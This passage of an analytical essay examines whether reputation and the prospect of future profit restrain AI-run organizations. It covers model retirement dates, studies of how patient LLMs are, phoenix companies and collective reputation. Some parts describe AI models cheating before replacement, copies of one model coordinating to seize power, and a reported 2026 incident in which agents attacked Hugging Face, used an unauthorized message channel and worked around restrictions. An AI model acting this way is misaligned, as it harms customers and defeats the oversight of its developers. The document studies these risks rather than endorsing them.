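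In practice, AI models have stayed in service for much less time than executives' careers last. The table measures each model's time in service from the date in its technical name to its retirement from Anthropic's own platforms, using the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model | Version date | Retirement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
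| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 (planned) | 14 |

A company that uses a model may drop it before the model's developer does. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would stop offering GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on February 17, 2026, about six months after their release. Anthropic kept offering Opus 4.1 to its own customers until August.

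Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. A model that runs a company and reads the company's email could therefore learn its retirement date two months ahead.

Training may shorten a model's horizon further. Developers often reward a model for finishing a task, such as writing a program that passes its tests. A shortcut that causes trouble a month later earns the same reward as careful work unless the developer checks for such shortcuts. This gives little reason to expect the model to care about distant profit, though it doesn't prove that the model's goals will be short-term, since training can produce aims that nobody intended.

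### When everything speeds up

Competition could shorten the life of the organization itself. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI systems may think much faster than people, which might make wars and major shifts of power more frequent. If ten years' worth of upheaval happened in one year, a company's half-life would fall from ten years to one, its yearly chance of survival would be 50 percent, and V would fall from 80 to about 9.

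But an economy that moved ten times as fast might also do ten times as much business. If profit rose from 10 to 100 a year, V would be about 91, slightly higher than before, because interest would have less time to reduce the value of later profit. The number of deals an organization expects to complete before it closes matters more here than the number of years it expects to last. Faster competition therefore weakens restraint only if the danger of closure or the gain from cheating grows faster than ordinary business.

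A race to build the best model could make the competing companies less patient. If the company with the best model takes most of the market, each new release threatens every rival, even if their customers buy no more than before.

### Whether a system would care about its successor's profits

Suppose a firm has a 95 percent chance of surviving each year, but only a 50 percent chance of both surviving and keeping the same AI model. If the model values only the profit earned before its replacement, V falls from 95 to about 9, even though the firm's chance of survival hasn't changed. If the model instead had a fixed term of one year, V would be less than 10 at the start of the term and zero by the end.

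The result changes if the model also cares about what happens after it is gone. Let w be the weight it gives to a unit of profit earned under a later model, compared with a unit earned under its own management. If it gives every later model the same weight,

V = 9.1 + 85.9w.

The model might instead care less about the profit of each later successor, weighting its immediate successor's profit by w, the next model's by w², and so on.

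| Weight on the successor's profit (w) | V if all later models count equally | V if concern weakens with each replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 31 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 86 | 62 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |

Even modest concern for all later models would restore much of what a model has to lose. If that concern instead weakens with each successor, a model that values its immediate successor's profit half as much as its own still has only about two years' profit to lose.

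A system whose only aim is for the company to prosper has a w of 1. For a system with aims of its own, w depends on what the successor would do with the company. GitHub suggested replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.6, so a successor may well come from the same developer. Its aims could still differ, and models from the same developer have differed widely in how often they cooperate.

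Retirement may also not be permanent. Anthropic has promised to preserve its retired models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and hopes to make past models available again. A model that valued running again would have something to lose after retirement, but only if misconduct made its return less likely. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes "retirement interviews" in which the company asks models for their views on their own retirement. These could reveal whether a model claims to care about its successor, though a model would give up nothing by claiming this.

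An AI system that does not care what happens after it is replaced may cheat customers or try to seize power before then. But greater patience can also encourage a system to seize power.

### Asking language models to choose between sooner and later

Researchers have given language models the questions economists use to measure human patience, such as whether to take a sum now or a larger one later. The results have changed as the models changed. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted later money more steeply than people do. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people from 53 countries and found that the models clustered at the patient end.

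Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, also found models more patient than people. A common formula values a sum x after a delay of d days at

x / (1 + kd),

where a lower k means more patience. For people k was about 0.013, and for the models it was three to eight times lower. At these rates, $100 in a year is worth about $17 now to a person and between $39 and $63 to a model.

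A company with a hurdle rate of 12.2 percent would value the same $100 at $89. The models in this test were therefore more patient than people answering a questionnaire but less patient than companies planning investments. The comparison is rough because people discount small sums more heavily than large ones and the questionnaire used small sums.

This formula also allows a decision-maker to change its mind as a reward comes closer. With k at 0.013, $150 in 60 days is worth only $84 today, so $100 today is the better choice. If both dates are a year further away, the $150 is worth more. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later fit this kind of curve, and that more capable models tended to follow it more closely. An organization run by such a model might plan to stay honest next year and then cheat when the opportunity arrived.

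Many of the answers language models give about delayed rewards make little sense. In *Artificial Finance*, several models made choices that implied a discount factor above 1, as if they would rather receive the same sum later than now. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models did not consistently become more willing to wait when the reward for waiting grew or the delay shrank.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In some questions the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the $20,000 would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, still chose the ten-year sum about half the time, largely because of the order in which the options appeared. Only leading commercial models gave sensible answers at least 95 percent of the time. A small model's apparent patience may therefore reflect only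 a failure to account for the deadline.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate a model's preferences from its incompetence. It scores patience together with consistency and the ability to find the best choice when the goal is clear. Most recent models did well on consistency and ability, and rewording the patience test in 36 ways had little effect on the results.

Wording mattered far more in a different task. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked models how much money a user should accept for a one-hour delay. With two versions of the question, Mistral Large 3 gave average amounts between about $9 and $18 across continents, but with a third it gave the maximum of $25 for all 193 countries. Because the task concerns the user's time, it is weak evidence of how patient the model itself is, but it shows how easily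 wording can change such answers.

### From answers to conduct

A model asked to choose between money now and more money later doesn't receive the money or wait for it. Its answer may repeat what a finance textbook recommends or imitate what people usually choose. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model attributed its answer to a model of how people commonly make decisions rather than to a preference of its own. The paper also reports that prompts encouraging concern for the future shifted some reasoning models' choices toward later rewards.

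Owners may become able to adjust how patient an AI-run organization is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it was running, which raised the relative odds of it choosing long-term options by a factor of about 3.4. An owner under pressure to report higher earnings could instead make the AI less patient.

The answers support the limited conclusion that the best recent models can compare sooner and later rewards competently, so an inability to think ahead is becoming a less likely explanation when one of them cheats early. But a model's preference for $150 later over $100 now does not show whether it would give up a profitable lie to keep a customer for ten years.

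### Measurements that would settle the matter

Researchers could use a simulated business to test whether a model gives weight to profit earned after it is replaced. Each run would start with the same model and cover a year in a market where cheating reduces later sales. In some runs, the model would be told that a copy of itself would take over after six months, and in others that a model from another developer would. A control group would have no replacement. If honesty declined before both kinds of replacement, the outgoing model would seem to give little weight to later profit. If it declined only before another developer's model took over, the weight would seem to depend on which model came next.

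The instructions would have to make the company's long-run profit the goal in every run. Otherwise a model that cheated in month five might be obeying an instruction to maximize its own results.

Researchers would also have to distinguish impatience from poor planning, because both can make a model ignore distant losses. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to do this by estimating a model's discount factor, how often it looks only one step ahead, and how often it chooses at random. Help with planning should improve the behavior of a model that overlooks later losses, but it would do little for one that predicts them and gives them little weight.

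Records from real companies could show whether complaints and broken agreements increase before a model upgrade, as negative ratings did before sellers left eBay. The upgrade date should matter only if the model knew or could guess it. Companies that changed models unexpectedly would be a useful comparison.

The lifespans of AI-run organizations will be hard to estimate at first, because most of them will still be young. Daepp and colleagues calculated a half-life of seven years when they left out companies still operating at the end of their data, and ten to twelve years when they included them. Early studies that counted only the AI-run companies that had already closed would likewise underestimate how long such companies last.

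## Whether an organization can escape a bad name

When a company closes, its owners may have moved the business into a new company and left the old one's debts and bad record behind. The restraint condition assumes that an organization exposed as a cheat loses its future profit, V, but one that can start again under another name loses only the cost of doing so.

Call this re-entry cost F. It includes registering a company, finding customers again and accepting low prices until they trust the new name. If F is smaller than V, an exposed firm will pay F and carry on. If F is larger, the firm will close and lose V. The restraint condition becomes

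g ≤ q × min(V, F),

where min(V, F) is the smaller of the two amounts. The table shows the largest gain that the firm with V at 95 would pass up.

| Re-entry cost (F) | If exposure is certain | If the chance of exposure is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 6 |
| 95 or more | 95 | 28.5 |

When F is 1, better prospects don't make the firm more honest, because the penalty stays at 1 even if V rises from 95 to 165. A bond still works because the firm forfeits it whatever name it uses next.

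### Leaving the debts with the old company

A phoenix company carries on a failed company's business without its debts. Suppose a building firm owes 500 in taxes, wages and suppliers' bills, and has equipment and contracts worth 200. In a lawful rescue, an independent insolvency practitioner sells these assets at market value, possibly to a new company with the same owner, and the creditors share 200. In the illegal version, the owner transfers the assets to the new company for 10 and abandons the old one. The creditors share 10, and the owner is 190 better off. Unlike a looter, this owner wants the business to survive.

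Investigators look for family members as directors, a similar trading name, and the same premises or mobile number, according to an Australian Senate committee report. But a parliamentary record shows that an official of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, told senators that tracking assets from one entity to another was very difficult.

A man in Britain ran two fire-alarm companies, one after the other. According to the Insolvency Service's *Burton fire alarms boss banned after failing to pay more than £300,000* (2026), they left about £328,000 in taxes unpaid, while he paid himself about £387,000. The tax authority received £5,368. The companies paid their employees and other business costs. Workers and suppliers could have refused to deal with him again, but a tax authority can't choose whom it taxes, so he had little to fear from a bad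 reputation with it. He is banned from running companies for six years.

The best-known estimate, by the accounting firm PwC in 2018, put the direct cost of illegal phoenix activity in Australia at 2.85 to 5.13 billion Australian dollars for 2015–16, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Addressing Illegal Phoenix Activity* (2019). Businesses lost $1.16 to $3.17 billion of this and employees $31 to $298 million, Austaxpolicy reports, which leaves a loss of about $1.66 billion to the government. Part of the direct cost is a transfer from creditors to dishonest owners. PwC separately estimated that the whole economy lost up to $3.5 billion, or 0.21 percent of output, according to *Phoenixing costs Australia's economy $5 billion, finds PwC report* (2018).

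Mondaq's *The Rise Of Phoenix Companies In A Tightening Economy* attributes a newer figure of about $4.89 billion a year to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). This is within PwC's range, so it isn't evidence that the problem has grown. The ATO leads a taskforce, set up in 2014, against phoenix activity. By September 30, 2026, its program had returned more than $1.51 billion, according to the ATO's *About the Phoenix Taskforce*, which is less than PwC's lowest estimate of the cost of a single year.

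### A number that follows the director

A record attached to a company is of little use against someone who can form another. The Australian National Audit Office found that, in one case, the Australian Taxation Office gave its partners information about 4,412 companies and trusts linked to 110 people, an average of about 40 each.

Australia ties a company's record to its human directors through director identification numbers. Directors prove their identity once and keep the same 15-digit number for life. The system has operated since November 2021, but Clayton Utz's *Director IDs, deregistration and digital-first registers* explains that the numbers were largely separate from the register of companies. A law passed on June 29, 2026 will link the two from July 1, 2027.

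Enforcement has so far concerned people who failed to get a director ID number, as in the case covered by Gupta (2026) in *Sydney court fines two directors $10,000 each for failing to comply*. The new law lets ASIC disqualify directors who don't comply and deregister companies that give false information, according to Hall & Wilcox's *DIN or out?*. It also lets directors replace their home address in public records, according to AICD's *Director ID and ASIC Companies Register reforms*. Regulators will therefore find it easier to connect a director's companies, but customers will lose home addresses as one way to do so themselves.

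A director identification number makes it harder to invent a director or hide behind a misspelled name, but it does not identify a person who gives orders through a cousin with a genuine number and a clean record.

### Changing the name on the van

A firm can also remain the same company and change only the name that customers see. McDevitt (2011), in *Names and Reputations*, studied this among residential plumbing firms. A firm whose record of complaints was one standard deviation worse than average was 133.2 percent more likely to change its name. Firms with long track records were less likely to do so, as one would expect if they had more to lose.

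Firms that had spent more on investments such as advertising were more likely to change their names than to leave the business. This weakens Klein and Leffler's argument that sunk spending keeps a firm honest, at least where some of what the firm bought remains useful under a new name.

Customers can sometimes learn about a firm's quality from its name. McDevitt (2014) found that Illinois plumbing firms whose names began with an A or a number, and so came first in alphabetical directories, received on average more than five times as many complaints as other plumbing firms. McDevitt argues that such names attract people with small, occasional jobs, who suit bad plumbers because those plumbers won't be hired again anyway. An earlier draft, *A Business by Any Other Name* (McDevitt 2010), also found worse service at firms that used several names to hide their reputations.

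The American airline ValuJet changed its name by buying another airline. In May 1996 one of its aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and regulators grounded the airline for about three months. In 1997 ValuJet bought the parent of a much smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name. Passengers who avoided ValuJet might not have recognized it under the new name, although regulators knew it was the same company. The airline had no fatal crash as AirTran, a name that Southwest Airlines retired at the end of 2014 after buying the company in 2011. A new name can therefore also free a reformed company from a record that no longer describes it, but passengers in 1997 had no way to know whether this airline had reformed.

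### Buying a good name

A newcomer with money can buy a clean record instead of earning one. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modeled a firm whose only asset is its name. In the model, customers see the name's record but not changes of owner, so a market for names always exists. A retiring owner can sell the name and therefore has a reason to protect its record. Tadelis (2002), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, showed that with such a market, old owners have as much reason to make an effort as young ones.

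In an invented example, 100 sellers start each year, and each stays in business for two years. Customers pay in advance for a job that is worth 100 if it succeeds. Half the sellers are skilled and succeed 80 percent of the time. The rest are opportunists, who fail unless they make an effort, and customers expect them to make none.

At the end of each year, 40 of the 100 retiring sellers and 40 of those entering their second year have had a success under their names. All 80 sellers are skilled. The 40 retiring sellers then sell their names to newcomers, half to skilled ones and half to opportunists, so skilled sellers now hold 60 of the 80 clean names. Customers would pay 80 for a job by a seller they knew was skilled, so they pay three quarters of that, 60, for a job under a clean name. Only 40 of the 120 sellers with new names are skilled, so those sellers get about 27. A clean name is worth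 the difference between the two prices, about 33.

An opportunist who makes an effort and succeeds gains this 33 at either age, by charging higher prices in the second year or by selling the name on retirement. If the effort required is small, some opportunists will make it, which narrows the gap between clean and new names. The market solves the last-period problem, but it also leaves 20 of the 80 clean names with opportunists who never earned them.

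Skilled sellers can't keep clean names away from opportunists by outbidding them. If only good sellers bought clean names, customers would pay even more to sellers who had one. Tadelis argued that opportunists would then bid the most, because they have worse prospects without a clean name.

Trade in names also reduces what young sellers gain from success. In the example, if nobody could sell a name, every clean name would belong to a skilled seller. Customers would pay 80 for a clean name and 30 for a new one, so a young seller's success would be worth 50 instead of 33, and a retiring seller's success would be worth nothing. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, found the same shift of gains from active to departing owners and concluded that trade leaves all sellers worse off because they have to wait for the money. Filipovich (2000) found that trade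 need not reduce cheating near the end and can make matters worse.

Making sales public would help customers notice when a new owner takes over. But Tadelis found that the market for names can then collapse. If it did, retiring owners would lose their reason to be honest, because they could no longer sell a good name.

*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson, finds that competent firms are most likely to buy an average reputation and build it up. Inept firms prefer either a very high reputation, which they use up, or a low one.

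The reason is that opinions about an excellent firm change slowly, which also lets old reputations fade. Suppose, as before, that one item in ten is defective with care and three in ten without. If customers think there is a 50 percent chance that a firm is competent, a sound item raises this to 56 percent. At 98 percent, it adds less than half a point, so a competent buyer of the firm gains almost nothing from good work, while an inept one can keep disappointing customers for some time. An AI-run organization that planned to cheat would also do best to buy an old company with an excellent record.

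### What everyone pays when new names are free

Customers can defend themselves by distrusting anyone new. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much honest newcomers lose from this distrust. In their model, players meet a random partner each round. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to a name.

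If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because other players punish anyone who defected in the round before. But a player who can change names freely can defect and return as a newcomer. To discourage this, established players have to treat newcomers badly. In the arrangement Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", a newcomer cooperates and an established player sometimes defects in return.

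Suppose a newcomer replaces one player in ten each round. Cheating another established player gains 1 now, and the cheater then has a 90 percent chance of playing the next round as a newcomer. If established players cheat newcomers about 58 percent of the time, being a newcomer for a round lowers a player's payoff by 1.11 on average. The expected loss from cheating is then 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1, which cancels the gain. The loss from a round as a newcomer is the re-entry cost F. Cheating newcomers wastes about 5 percent of what full cooperation would have earned, or 11 percent if one player in five is new each round.

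Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can do noticeably better in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes. For example, if players trusted all newcomers until somebody defected and then stopped cooperating for good, one accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone.

An entry fee could replace the dues without wasting anything, since somebody receives the money. But players value money differently. In the example, a player earns about 10 over an average stay. If money matters a hundred times less to rich players, the fee has to be about 111 to deter them, and poorer players would not join at that price.

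Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one lifelong identifier per community. The issuer checks who is asking but signs the identifier without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. People keep their privacy but cannot return under a second trusted name. Ford and Strauss (2008) agreed that the problem is disposable identities rather than anonymous ones, and proposed in-person events where each attendee receives one online identity.

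### Organizations that are cheap to found and copy

A human phoenix operator has to keep or replace workers, premises and a telephone number. An AI-run organization could open a new company with a copy of the same AI system, which would know everything the original knew. Investigators would often have no shared address or relatives to connect the two companies. The fact that both used the same model would be a weak clue, because many unrelated firms would use it too.

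Such an organization could also build up spare names by running, say, fifty small companies honestly, then cheating under one name at a time. Each record would still cost something to build, so F would not fall to zero, but the organization would not have to wait for customers to trust its next name.

Some organizations would struggle to escape a bad name by starting a new company, whether people or AIs ran them. A bank would need a new licence, and a supplier with a ten-year contract couldn't transfer it to the new company without the customer's consent. An organization that sells reports or software to strangers would lose much less by starting again.

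If AI-run organizations open and close quickly, honest ones will also suffer, because more of the market will consist of newcomers. In Friedman and Resnick's formula, once about 38 percent of players are new each round, established players have to cheat every newcomer to prevent name changes, and above that level even this isn't enough. Both results are extrapolations, because their proofs cover only turnover below 30 percent.

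### Identifiers and records for AI agents

Several proposals respond to Hadfield and Koh's point that AI agents lack the registration systems that exist for people and companies. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) suggests an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up details such as safety certificates and past incidents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the methods people use to log in to websites, so that an agent could prove who had authorized it and what it was allowed to do.

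A third approach puts the record on a public blockchain. ERC-8004, a standard in use on Ethereum since January 2026, gives each registered agent a token as its identity and lets customers leave ratings. NIST, the American standards agency, began work on agent standards in early 2026 and asked for comments on how to identify and authorize agents. These schemes are voluntary, but Friedman and Resnick showed that a voluntary identifier works if people distrust anyone without one and nobody can get more than one.

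| Scheme | What the record follows | What it fails to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Director identification number | A human director | The AI system that makes the decisions, or a person acting through a nominee |
| Chan and colleagues' identifier | A running instance | The same organization using a new instance, unless the record also names the operator |
| South and colleagues' credentials | The person who authorized the agent | Whoever is behind a person paid to authorize it |
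| ERC-8004 | A token on a blockchain | An owner who registers again, or who sells the key that controls the token |
| Ford and Strauss's events | A person who attends | An AI system using an identity that the person handed over |

ERC-8004 is also exposed to false ratings, because an owner can register a hundred agents and have them give one another high ratings. Everyone can see when a token is sold, but not when the company that holds it is sold, so a buyer could take over a clean record much as in Tadelis's model.

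Limiting each person to one identifier works because nobody can easily create another person. It is unclear what the limit should apply to for AI systems, since two copies might run separate businesses and one business might use a thousand copies. The identifier therefore has to be tied to something scarce, such as a human being, a licence or a deposit. If it is tied to a human being, an exposed organization can return by paying someone to lend it a name, and F falls to roughly that person's fee. Bans and fines raise the fee only if the people who lend their names expect the authorities to catch them.

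## When many organizations run on the same AI model

If a hundred firms run on the same AI model, customers may judge each firm by what the others have done. The firms then have a collective reputation, as groups do when outsiders cannot fully tell their members apart. Apple growers in one region and customs officers in one country are examples. A shared reputation can weaken a member's reason to behave well, because the other members bear part of the damage when it cheats. But it also gives them a reason to stop the cheating.

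### How a shared name dilutes the loss

Suppose customers learn that one of n equal firms has cheated, but not which one, and the group then loses future profit worth 95 in total. The culprit bears 1/n of this loss. If exposure is certain, a firm on its own would cheat only for a gain above 95. In a group of ten, any gain above 9.5 would be enough, and in a group of a hundred, any gain above 0.95.

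Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, treat a shared name as a common resource that each user depletes too fast, like a fishery. A firm uses up some of the name when it sells poor goods at a price that the group's past quality earned. In their model, N identical firms each choose a quality q. The price depends on the group's reputation R, which moves gradually toward the group's average quality. Once reputation has settled,

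p′(R) = (1 + rN/k) c′(q).

Here p′ is what one more point of reputation adds to the price, c′ is what one more point of quality costs, r is the interest rate and k is the speed at which customers learn. If p′ is 100, c′ equals q, r is 5 percent and k is 0.5 a year, a single firm would choose a quality of 91. Ten firms would each choose 50, and a hundred would each choose 9.

Winfree and McCluskey conclude that a minimum standard can make every firm in the group better off. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, also favor minimum standards where buyers can never identify the producer. But a standard has to measure what customers care about. Winfree and McCluskey describe how Washington State's apple grades rewarded color, shape and size, while the industry worried that its Red Delicious apples no longer tasted as good.

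Members can also police one another. *Organising collective reputation* (2016) describes two groups of Hungarian winemakers who set up quality assurance systems to protect their joint name. According to *Collective reputation, social norms, and participation*, large groups can work well when, for example, members know a lot about one another's quality and gain little from cheating compared with the premium for good work. In that model, requiring firms to make their goods traceable weakens the incentive for quality, presumably because members then have less reason to watch one another.

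### How a bad name outlasts the culprits

Outsiders usually have only partial information about a group's individual members. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) studies what happens when they also judge members by the group's past behavior. Each member's reason to be honest then depends on how honest the others have been. An example with invented numbers, based on Tirole's 1993 working paper, shows how this can trap a group.

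Suppose 40 percent of suppliers are always honest, 10 percent always cheat and 50 percent are opportunists. One supplier in ten leaves each year, and newcomers arrive in the same proportions. Each year, every supplier meets a new customer, and the customer has a 50 percent chance of finding out whether the supplier has ever cheated. A trusted supplier earns 10 a year more than a distrusted one, and a supplier gains 3.5 by cheating. The discount factor, which includes the chance of leaving, is 0.855. Customers trust a supplier with no known offense if they think it is at least 80 percent likely to be honest.

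While the opportunists behave well, that likelihood is 94 percent, so customers trust such suppliers. An opportunist who cheated would gain 3.5 now but face an expected loss next year worth 4.3 today, so opportunists do better by staying honest.

Suppose that for one year cheating is so profitable that every opportunist does it. Their records are then spoiled, and cheating again does not raise their chance of exposure, so they continue. Newcomers have clean records, but customers can't tell who is new. Even if every new opportunist were honest, a supplier with no known offense would at first be only 62 percent likely to be honest, and the figure would not reach 80 percent until the eighth year. A newcomer can gain about 16 by cheating during the seven years of distrust, while a clean record would be worth at most 11.5 afterwards, so it cheats. The next year's newcomers face the same choice.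 The distrust therefore continues after the original culprits have gone, and a one-year crackdown the year after the cheating began would not end it.

Tirole notes that the lasting effect depends on customers not knowing how long a supplier has been active. AI-run organizations might escape the trap if customers could verify that a firm had switched to a model released after the scandal, and if they believed the new model was really different.

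### Spillovers after real scandals

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the scandal reduced the annual sales of other German carmakers, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz, by 34.6 percent, and that buyers valued their vehicles at $2,057 less on average. If the firm with V at 95 permanently lost 34.6 percent of its profit, another company's fraud would cost it about 33.

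The toy recalls of 2007 had a similar effect. Most were for lead, and almost all the recalled toys were made in China. In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) found large losses among manufacturers that had recalled nothing. In their 2009 working paper, they estimated that Christmas sales of these companies' infant and preschool toys were about 25 percent lower than in earlier years. Toys go in and out of fashion quickly, so it is uncertain what sales would have been without the recalls.

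When a manufacturer recalled one type of toy, sales of its other types did not fall disproportionately. Customers may have blamed a practice that many manufacturers shared, or they may not have known which company made which toy. Freedman and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They also cite research in which plane crashes had little or no effect on demand for air travel, so a scandal does not always hurt other companies in the industry.

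If customers knew which firms ran on a discredited model, they might avoid only those firms. Otherwise, they might distrust AI-run organizations in general, including those that ran on other models.

### A hundred firms with one decision-maker

Customers would have more reason to generalize about firms that run on the same model than about carmakers from the same country. In Affonso's games, rates of cooperation differed widely between models, so one firm's conduct is evidence about other firms that use the same model. That evidence is incomplete because an owner's instructions may have caused a fraud that the model would not commit at another firm.

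If customers can identify the culprit, the dilution disappears and the culprit loses its full 95. The other 99 firms may lose their business too, but this doesn't make the culprit more honest, because it doesn't bear their losses.

Spillovers can even make firms less honest, because a firm has less future profit to protect if another firm's misconduct could ruin it. Suppose each of the other 99 firms has a 1 percent chance every year of a scandal that ends trust in every firm. The chance of a year without a scandal is then only 37 percent, so V falls from 95 to about 5. If that chance is 0.1 percent per firm, V is about 45.

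These figures treat the firms' decisions as separate. Copies of one model that face the same opportunity may well make the same choice, and the chance that someone notices rises with the number that cheat. Suppose each fraud has a 3 percent chance of exposure, and all hundred firms lose their V of 95 if even one fraud is exposed.

| What a copy assumes about the other 99 | Largest gain it would pass up |
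|---|---|
| They are honest whatever it does | 2.85 |
| They cheat whatever it does | 0.14 |
| They do whatever it does | 90 |

A copy that expects the others to cheat anyway has almost nothing left to protect. If it expects them to match its own choice, cheating carries a 95 percent chance that at least one fraud is discovered, so it would refuse nearly any gain below V. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence of what others will do.

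Matching choices are more dangerous for customers when the choice is to cheat. A customer who divides orders among ten unrelated suppliers, each with a 1 percent chance of cheating in a given year, will rarely lose more than one order. If the ten always act alike, the customer has a 1 percent chance of losing every order at once. The average loss is the same, but spreading the orders no longer protects the customer. Customers may also be unable to switch suppliers. If suppliers that run on other models could serve only a fifth of the market, the cheats would risk only a fifth of V, or 19.

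The danger is even greater if the copies have aims beyond their own firms. If they all wanted the same outcome, they could try to seize power together without having to divide the gains, as ordinary partners would.

An incident in July 2026 showed that many agents from one developer can break rules together. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents coordinated through an internal software registry that they had turned into an unauthorized message board. Because they had similar assignments and could message one another, the incident is weak evidence that copies working for separate firms would cheat at the same time.

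### The developer as guarantor

A developer whose AI model runs many firms is much like a franchise chain, because one firm's fraud can drive away the others. In a variant of Tirole's model, customers know only the average quality of a firm's goods, and its workers take care because the firm dismisses those it catches shirking. A developer that can see how firms use its AI model could similarly cut off those that cheat.

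Suppose the developer expects fees worth 9.5 from each of a hundred users, and a scandal would cost it the full 950. It gains by dropping a suspect user if keeping that user creates more than a 1 percent chance of scandal. But if one user pays half the fees, dropping that user costs 475, and the threshold rises to 50 percent. The developer therefore has strong reasons to police small users but much weaker reasons to police its largest. It may also try to hide a fraud, since exposure would cost it ten times as much as it would cost the culprit.

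Winfree and McCluskey (2020), in *Collective Reputation and Quality in Online Platforms*, consider minimum standards and warranties as ways to protect a platform's shared reputation. If a warranty required an AI developer to compensate victims, the developer would have another reason to act against a large user. But a developer can't cut off users who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

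Tirole adds that a firm may be unable to recover from a period of lax management unless it dismisses everyone, including honest workers. The equivalent for a developer would be withdrawing the model from all its users. A government order can also restrict users' access regardless of how they have behaved. According to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*, in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models on national security grounds, and later lifted the restrictions.

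### After the intrusions of 2026

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have acknowledged that their models entered real computer systems without permission during research or tests. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI's agents worked around their restrictions, while the other three companies blamed test environments that they or their contractors had left connected to the internet.

Investigators have looked beyond the company with the most serious incident. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, is also investigating other AI companies. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that more than 20 state attorneys general have asked Congress to regulate large AI models in general. But Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic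 following safety failures* reports that eight states sued OpenAI alone over alleged breaches of consumer protection law. Since other developers also had incidents, the wider inquiries are not clear evidence that one company's incident brought scrutiny on the others.

Banks provide a cleaner case because the incidents had not affected any of them. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, citing unnamed sources, reports that several banks nevertheless limited how long their agents could work and blocked their access to passwords and activity records. One source described a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models. ČT24's *Banky se obávají AI agentů. I svých vlastních* adds that banks are considering a "red button" to disconnect a faulty agent. All the major US banks still use AI agents.

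Hugging Face did not boycott OpenAI either. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that Hugging Face analyzed the attack with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because leading American models refused the task. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted organizations wider access to its models. The report describes fears that customers will move to Chinese developers, but these fears are more about the refusals than about distrust of OpenAI.

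Some critics judge the technology as a whole. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, argues that similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that no current agent can be trusted. Such a recall would also punish careful developers and their users.

The intrusions came from the developers' own research and testing, not from businesses that used their models, so they are little evidence of how customers would treat a hundred firms after one of them committed fraud. But they show that the company best placed to police a model's users may have trouble controlling the model itself.

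### When a shared model strengthens restraint

Sharing a model should make ordinary fraud less attractive if the developer can detect it and cut off the firm responsible. Suppose customers discover three frauds in ten and the developer catches half of the rest. The chance of exposure rises from 0.3 to 0.65, and the largest gain that the firm with V at 95 would pass up rises from 28.5 to about 62. This calculation assumes that losing access to the model would ruin the firm. If the firm could switch to another model the next day, the threat of being cut off would do little to deter it.

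Dilution is the stronger effect where customers cannot trace a fraud to a particular firm and the developer does not check. Adding firms then makes each one less careful, as in Winfree and McCluskey's model. Public records that link each fraud to a firm would restore that firm's own stake, even if the developer did nothing.

When a rare and very large gain is at stake, the main danger is that copies of the model act together. The developer could still stop them by shutting the model down, but only if it noticed the plan in time and the copies were running on computers it controlled.

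## Whether reputation disciplines dominant and rescued firms

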